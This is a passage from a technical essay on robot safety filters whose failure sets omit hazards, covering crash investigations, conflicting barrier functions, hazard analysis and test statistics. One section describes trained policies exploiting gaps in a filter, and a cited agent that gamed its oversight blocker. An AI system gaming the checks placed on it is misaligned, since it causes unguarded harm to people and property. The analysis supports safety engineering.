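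Verified software also has some redundancy. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can fail only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching one. IronFleet's specification allowed the server to count a request twice, but the server didn't. A robot has the same protection if its task controller would stay away from the omitted hazard even without a filter.

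Jones (2017), in a mailing list reply titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, argues that researchers should compare verified systems with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. Fonseca and colleagues did look at a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users.

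For safety filters, the corresponding comparison would be between a month spent computing V more accurately and a month spent improving F̂. Neither the software study nor the crash investigations made this comparison.

### What an incomplete specification is worth

A second objection is that a filter with an incomplete failure set still prevents real accidents. Suppose a fleet of robots would have 100 accidents a year without a filter, of which 90 are collisions that F̂ covers and 10 involve overhanging tabletops. A perfect filter for F̂ would leave only the 10 tabletop accidents. If all accidents are equally serious, tabletop accidents would have to increase more than tenfold before the filter did more harm than good.

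The Tempe investigation partly supports this. The car came from the factory with Volvo's own emergency braking, which only had to detect an imminent collision and brake, a much narrower job than that of Uber's system. Uber's system switched it off while driving, because the two companies thought that the radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations were Volvo's own and assumed ideal sensors, but they suggest that a limited safeguard could have saved her life.

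The benefit shrinks if people take more risks because the filter is there. The operator in Tempe looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB describes such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. A company might also send its robots into more crowded places because it has a proof of safety. In the example, the number of remaining accidents would then rise above 10, though probably not tenfold.

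### Whether optimisation finds the gaps

Some worry that a task policy trained under a filter will be drawn to the hazards that F̂ leaves out. The argument is easiest to see with a choice of routes. Suppose a robot earns more reward the sooner it arrives, and nothing in its reward penalises damage:

| Route | Time | What happens | Included in F̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a shelf of boxes | 10 s | Boxes fall | Yes |
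| Past a hanging tablecloth | 12 s | The cloth catches and dishes fall | No |
| Around the room | 15 s | Nothing | No |

Without a filter, the best policy goes through the boxes and knocks them over. The filter blocks that route, so the policy learns to go past the tablecloth and breaks dishes instead. If F̂ had included both hazards, the policy would have gone around the room.

A policy enters a gap in the specification only if doing so increases its reward. If the route past the tablecloth took 16 seconds, the policy would go around the room and the omission would do no harm. Some hazards also reduce the reward. A robot that hits a tabletop loses time, so a policy that learns by trial and error will come to avoid it. A policy is most likely to exploit an omission when the damage doesn't slow the task.

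The policy also has to train or plan its actions with the filter in place. A controller trained before the filter is added can't adapt to the gaps, but overrides may still push it into one. In the simulation by Parma and colleagues, overrides caused an arm to swing into the operator's workspace.

If the argument holds, training a policy under the filter weakens the redundancy that protects verified software. A separately designed task controller may happen to avoid a hazard that the specification omits, but a policy optimised under the filter is less likely to, because training rewards any shortcut the filter allows.

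The experimental evidence is much more limited. The best example is the Road Runner program from Saunders and colleagues, which could earn more points by dying and so exploited a mistake by the Blocker. But this happened in only one of their three games, and the mistake involved an unusual picture rather than a hazard nobody had thought of.

The two road crashes are not evidence of a policy learning to exploit a filter, because investigators traced them to errors in detection, prediction and design. A direct test would train the same policy with a complete failure set, with one hazard left out of the set, and with no filter, then compare how often each version ran into that hazard. If the policy trained with the incomplete set ran into it more often than the one trained with no filter, the filter itself would have caused the increase.

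## Combining sources and testing for omissions

The sources of F̂ tend to leave out different things, so an engineer can close some of the gaps in one source by adding another:

| Source | What it assumes | Typical error | Who can inspect it | Does it carry over to another robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written constraints | Someone has listed every hazard, and the robot can measure it | An omitted hazard or a wrong variable | Anyone who can read the formula | Yes, unless the formula includes one robot's stopping distance |
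| Safe demonstrations | The demonstrator pursued a known goal almost optimally and had to avoid every hazard | Unvisited safe places count as failures, or a hazard far from the route counts as safe | An engineer, who can plot the set if it has few variables | Usually only after a new reachability computation |
| Labelled images | Failures are visible, and the recordings include every kind | A kind of failure that is missing from the data | Anyone can check the labels, but only tests show where the boundary lies | The labels may, but the classifier needs similar images |
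| Latent states of a world model | The latent state keeps the details that matter, and the predictions are accurate | A safe scene and a failure have nearly the same latent state | An engineer, using pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard | No, because the model has learned how one robot moves |
| An image or sentence at run time | The software interprets the request as the user meant it | A wrong generalisation from one example | The user, if the system displays a rule or a shape | The request does, but the network behind it may not |

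Written constraints are the easiest to inspect and reuse, so it makes sense to write down any constraint that has a formula and use a classifier for the rest. For the arm with the bag of sweets, that could mean a written rule about distance from people and a classifier for spills.

### Two correct filters that conflict

If a state should count as a failure whenever either source marks it, the combined failure set is the union of the two sets. Its margin is the smaller of their margins, as for a list of written constraints:

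F̂ = F̂₁ ∪ F̂₂, ℓ = min{ℓ₁, ℓ₂}

*Domain Adaptive Safety Filters via Deep Operator Learning* (2024) gives corresponding rules for other combinations. For example, taking the larger margin marks a state as a failure only if both sources do. This reduces false alarms, but F̂ then omits any hazard that either source omits.

The two margins may use different scales. If the distance rule gives 3 m and the classifier gives 0.9, the minimum is 0.9, although this doesn't mean that a spill is closer than a collision. The minimum still has the correct sign, so the failure set is correct. A barrier function also depends on the size of the margin, so the engineer may have to rescale one of the two margins.

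Taking the minimum doesn't work for the safety value function. If V₁ and V₂ are the value functions for the two failure sets, and V is the one for their union, then

V(x) ≤ min{V₁(x), V₂(x)}

V₁ is based on the best way to evade the first hazard, and V₂ on the best way to evade the second. If these differ, the machine can carry out only one of them, and V may be lower than both V₁ and V₂. The unsafe set for the two hazards together can therefore be larger than the union of their separate unsafe sets.

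Suppose a vehicle drives down a corridor 3 m wide. It always moves forward at 1 m/s, can move sideways at up to 0.5 m/s, and can't stop or turn back. Three metres ahead, a low cabinet covers the left 2 m of the corridor, so the vehicle can pass it only on the right. Above it, a second cabinet hangs across the right 2 m, and the vehicle is tall enough to hit it, so the vehicle can pass that one only on the left. The vehicle starts in the middle, and the margin is its sideways clearance:

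| Failure set | Best route | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and left cabinet | 0.5 m from the right wall | 0.5 m |
| Walls and right cabinet | 0.5 m from the left wall | 0.5 m |
| Walls and both cabinets | None (the least bad is straight ahead) | −0.5 m |

The vehicle is outside both separate unsafe sets, but it can't avoid a collision. If it has one filter for each cabinet, both filters let it drive straight until it is 1 m away. One then commands a full swerve to the right and the other a full swerve to the left. Each command is correct if only that filter's cabinet is considered. A filter computed for both cabinets would intervene earlier, while the vehicle could still take another route.

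Barrier functions can conflict in the same way. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) warns that some action may satisfy each constraint separately while no single action satisfies them all. If u is the vehicle's sideways speed, positive to the right, the two constraints at 1 m from the cabinets are

u − 0.5 ≥ 0 and −u − 0.5 ≥ 0

Adding them gives −1 ≥ 0, which is false, so no value of u satisfies both. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) generalizes this test by requiring the weighted constants to add up to at least zero whenever positive weights make the action cancel out. But the test covers only the present state. At 3 m from the cabinets, driving straight satisfies both filters, so the test finds no conflict even though failure is already unavoidable.

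Vehicles that can stop may have the same problem. Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, give the example of a vehicle heading into a corner between two walls. Suppose the walls meet at a right angle, and the vehicle is 0.25 m from the corner and moving straight towards it at 1 m/s. It can brake at 1 m/s² and also accelerate sideways at 1 m/s². It can barely avoid the left wall by braking and accelerating right, and the right wall by braking and accelerating left. The two sideways accelerations cancel, leaving only the braking, which needs 0.5 m to stop the vehicle. The vehicle therefore reaches the corner at about 0.7 m/s.

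Breeden and Panagou address this conflict by designing each barrier function as if only part of the machine's acceleration were available. In this example, if each function is designed for half the braking and half the sideways acceleration, both place the boundary 0.5 m from the corner, and full braking from there satisfies both. Where this isn't enough, a second algorithm removes the states in which the functions still conflict. The resulting safe set is usually smaller than necessary.

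An engineer can safely compute the sets separately if each hazard concerns a separate part of the system and the parts share no controls. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, prove that the unsafe set of the union then equals the union of the unsafe sets. The vehicle in the corner would meet this condition if one wall were straight ahead and the other directly to its side, because it could brake to avoid the first and accelerate sideways to avoid the second without either manoeuvre interfering with the other.

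Traffic seldom meets this condition, since each vehicle has one steering control for avoiding all the others. In *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016) simulated vehicles that travel at constant speed and avoid whichever other vehicle is the greatest threat. The avoidance manoeuvre is guaranteed to work for two vehicles, but in a run with three, the vehicles kept switching which other vehicle they avoided and ended up in each other's danger zones. A coordinator fixed this by making the first vehicle avoid the second, the second avoid the third, and the third avoid the first. With this rule, all three vehicles stayed safe in each of 200 simulations. Chen, Shih and Tomlin prove that the rule works for three cooperating vehicles, but they have no guarantee for more.

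Computing the joint unsafe set exactly may take too much computation, and an approximation may do worse than combining separate sets. Derajić trained a barrier function for one pedestrian and combined copies of it for a crowd, using a smooth approximation of the minimum. The simulated robot, which couldn't drive slower than 0.25 m/s, crossed without a collision in about 95% of scenarios with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. With 15 pedestrians, the best of four other planners succeeded in 64%. One of the four had learned joint unsafe sets for whole scenes. Preparing a joint planner of that kind took about 35 hours, and preparing the single-pedestrian function took about six minutes.

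Some of the robot's failures may have happened because several pedestrians together blocked every escape route. In others, a pedestrian may have turned more sharply than the model assumed, or the robot may have detected a pedestrian too late. Derajić's experiment doesn't show how many failures had each cause, but it does suggest that errors from learning a joint set can outweigh errors from combining separate sets.

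A hazard that every source leaves out will be missing from their union, F̂. To find it, the engineer needs tests whose definition of failure doesn't come from F̂.

### Measuring outcomes independently

The delivery robot that drove into the tabletop could carry a contact strip at table height during testing. Its scanner records would still show no violations, but the strip would register every collision. Kim and colleagues similarly used an infrared camera to measure the wax's temperature, which their colour-only filter couldn't detect.

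An independent sensor can reveal an omitted hazard, a misplaced boundary or a wrong variable, but only if it measures the harm in question. A contact strip, for example, won't detect a scorched worktop. It also won't reveal that a failure set is too large, because a robot that refuses a harmless action makes no contact. To find that error, the engineer has to run the refused actions without the filter, preferably in simulation.

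The sensor shows that something went wrong but not why. Gao and colleagues make this point about a gripper that closes without securing a cup, which can happen because the position estimate is out of date, the grip is unsuitable, or the movement comes too late. After a collision, the engineer similarly has to work out whether the fault lies in F̂, the dynamics model or the brakes.

Incident reports can cover harms that no sensor was installed to detect, but they accumulate slowly. If a hazard causes an average of one accident per 100,000 hours of operation, the chance of seeing at least one in 50,000 hours is only 39%.

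Near misses happen more often than accidents, so reports of them can give earlier warning. However, if the software logs a near miss only when V is close to zero, it will overlook near misses with hazards that F̂ omits. People nearby can report these, but only if they notice them.

### Comparing two definitions

An engineer who has both a written rule and a classifier can run them on the same recordings and find the scenes where they disagree, without needing labels. Each disagreement means either that one definition omits a failure or that the other marks a safe scene as a failure, and a person can then judge which.

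Comparing two definitions works best if they make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each misses 100 out of 1,000 failures. If the misses are independent, the definitions will disagree on about 180 failures and both will miss about 10. But if both rely on the same camera and it can't detect a hazard, they may miss the same 100 failures and never disagree.

Two definitions can also share an omission. Nakamura and colleagues compared their image-based filter with an exact computation, and both were supposed to avoid the same disc. The comparison would not have revealed a second obstacle missing from both.

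### Systematic hazard analysis

*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is designed to find problems like the conflict between the two cabinet filters. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that older methods mainly identify components that break, whereas STPA also identifies unsafe interactions between components that work correctly.

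The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of which parts of the system control which others. For each command in the diagram, they ask how it could cause harm. For the delivery robot's command to drive forward, they might write:

| Problem with the command | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | The robot drives into a tabletop above its scanner |
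| The controller doesn't give it when it should | The robot stays in a lift doorway while the doors close |
| The controller gives it too early or too late | The robot sets off while someone is still unloading it |
| The controller keeps it up for too long | The robot pushes on through a curtain and hits the person behind it |

Finally, they look for the causes of each result. In the first row, the cause is a scanner that detects objects only at 20 cm above the floor, so the engineer can add a sensor and include the tabletop in F̂. The harm in the second row happens while the robot is standing still, so a rule about driving into objects would not cover it.

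The work grows quickly with the size of the system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) identifies this as a major limitation, since analysts often find all four problems for every command. A robot with ten commands would then have 40 entries, and five possible causes per entry would mean 200 causes to examine.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects in Google's services. They judged that finding these at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight and concerned software reliability rather than robot safety. The study suggests that STPA can find serious omissions, but it doesn't show what proportion it finds.

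STPA can reveal omitted hazards and wrong variables. It can't show that a classifier has put the table's edge 10 cm too far back, because no diagram contains that boundary. The analysis also depends on the initial list of losses. If nobody lists damage to furniture, the analysts have no reason to ask which commands could cause it.

### Choosing which scenes to label

Engineers can locate a misplaced boundary with few labels if they choose the scenes well. Suppose a user wants a robot to keep its distance from a painting. She can't name the distance, but she can say whether a photograph shows the robot too close. If the boundary lies between 0 and 128 cm, the software can first show her the robot at 64 cm, then at 32 or 96 cm depending on her answer. Each label halves the remaining range, so seven labels locate the boundary to within 1 cm if she answers consistently.

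For a classifier, the corresponding scenes are those with a margin close to zero, where a new label is most likely to move the boundary. Labelling only these scenes won't reveal a hazard that the classifier confidently scores as safe. If the scorched worktop has a margin of 1.4, the software will never select it for labelling. The engineer therefore needs to label some scenes at random and some that other methods have flagged.

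She can also construct pairs of scenes in which a small change makes a safe action dangerous, as Mootz and colleagues did by moving the block in the maze. Such pairs can reveal a type of failure that goes undetected even when the overall miss rate is low.

Automated searches can find unusual routes to a known failure. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses reachability to find the states from which a camera-guided controller will enter the failure set. This can expose controller errors that random testing would miss, but it can't find failures outside the set that someone has supplied.

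### What 300 trials can show

Suppose an engineer tests F̂ on 300 independent examples of failure, and F̂ includes all of them. If F̂ really missed a share p of such failures, the chance of this perfect result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A miss rate above about 1% would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time. The engineer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that F̂ misses no more than about 1% of failures like those she tested. For large tests, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples:

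| Failures tested, with none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If she finds one miss in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If she then corrects F̂, she can't count the same 300 examples again, because she has now fitted it to them. The same calculation applies to whole runs. The latent filters that prevented every spill in 60 trials could still have a spill rate of up to 4.9%.

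The examples have to be independent, so 300 video frames from ten spills count as roughly ten examples, and the limit is 26%.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of failures that the engineer sampled. If 290 of her examples are collisions and 10 are spills, the limit for spills alone is again 26%. If she has no examples of burns, the test sets no limit on the share of burns that F̂ misses. As with conformal prediction, adding more collision examples would not change this.

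### Whether a failure set can be complete

Engineers can reasonably argue that their failure set is complete when the setting is closed. In a fenced robot cell, they know the robot, its tools, the parts it handles and the positions a person could occupy. They can ask how every moving part and every source of heat or pressure could hurt someone. An interlock that stops the robot when the gate opens helps keep the setting as they described it. The premise that F̂ contains every reachable failure then rests partly on checkable facts, such as whether the gate is shut and the robot has the right tool.

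The argument can still fail, because analysts with a complete description of the equipment may not recognise every way it can cause harm. ISO says that it can't list every significant hazard even for industrial robots. But a closed setting gives the analysts a finite inventory to work through. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that without a systematic method, developers can't be highly confident that they have found every significant risk.

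A home has no such inventory. Residents buy new objects, visitors bring children and pets, and people disagree about what counts as damage. Schoellig and colleagues acknowledge that a system's constraints may be partly or entirely unknown in practice. Those who think F̂ can never be complete in such places conclude that designers can only keep revising it as they discover new failures.

How well revision works depends on how many kinds of hazard there are and how rare each one is. Compare two fleets that both start with one accident per 1,000 hours. Suppose that after each accident, the engineers add that kind of hazard to F̂ and it never causes another:

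| Kinds of hazard | Average time between accidents of each kind | Accidents per 1,000 hours at first | Accidents per 1,000 hours after 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 hours | 1 | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 hours | 1 | 0.9 |

In the first fleet, the engineers almost certainly encounter all ten kinds. In the second, they encounter only about 95 of the 1,000, so the accident rate hardly falls. Revising after accidents is therefore a reasonable plan if a few common hazards cause most of the harm, but a poor one if the harm comes from many rare hazards or if a single accident could kill someone. None of the experiments with learned filters ran long enough to show which pattern homes follow.

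A narrower claim of completeness is easier to defend. A designer of a household robot may be able to argue that F̂ includes every collision between the arm and a person, even if she can't argue that it includes every kind of damage. She can also make part of the home more like a closed setting, for example by keeping the robot out of the kitchen while the stove is on. If the household later wants the robot to cook, she will have to redo the hazard analysis.
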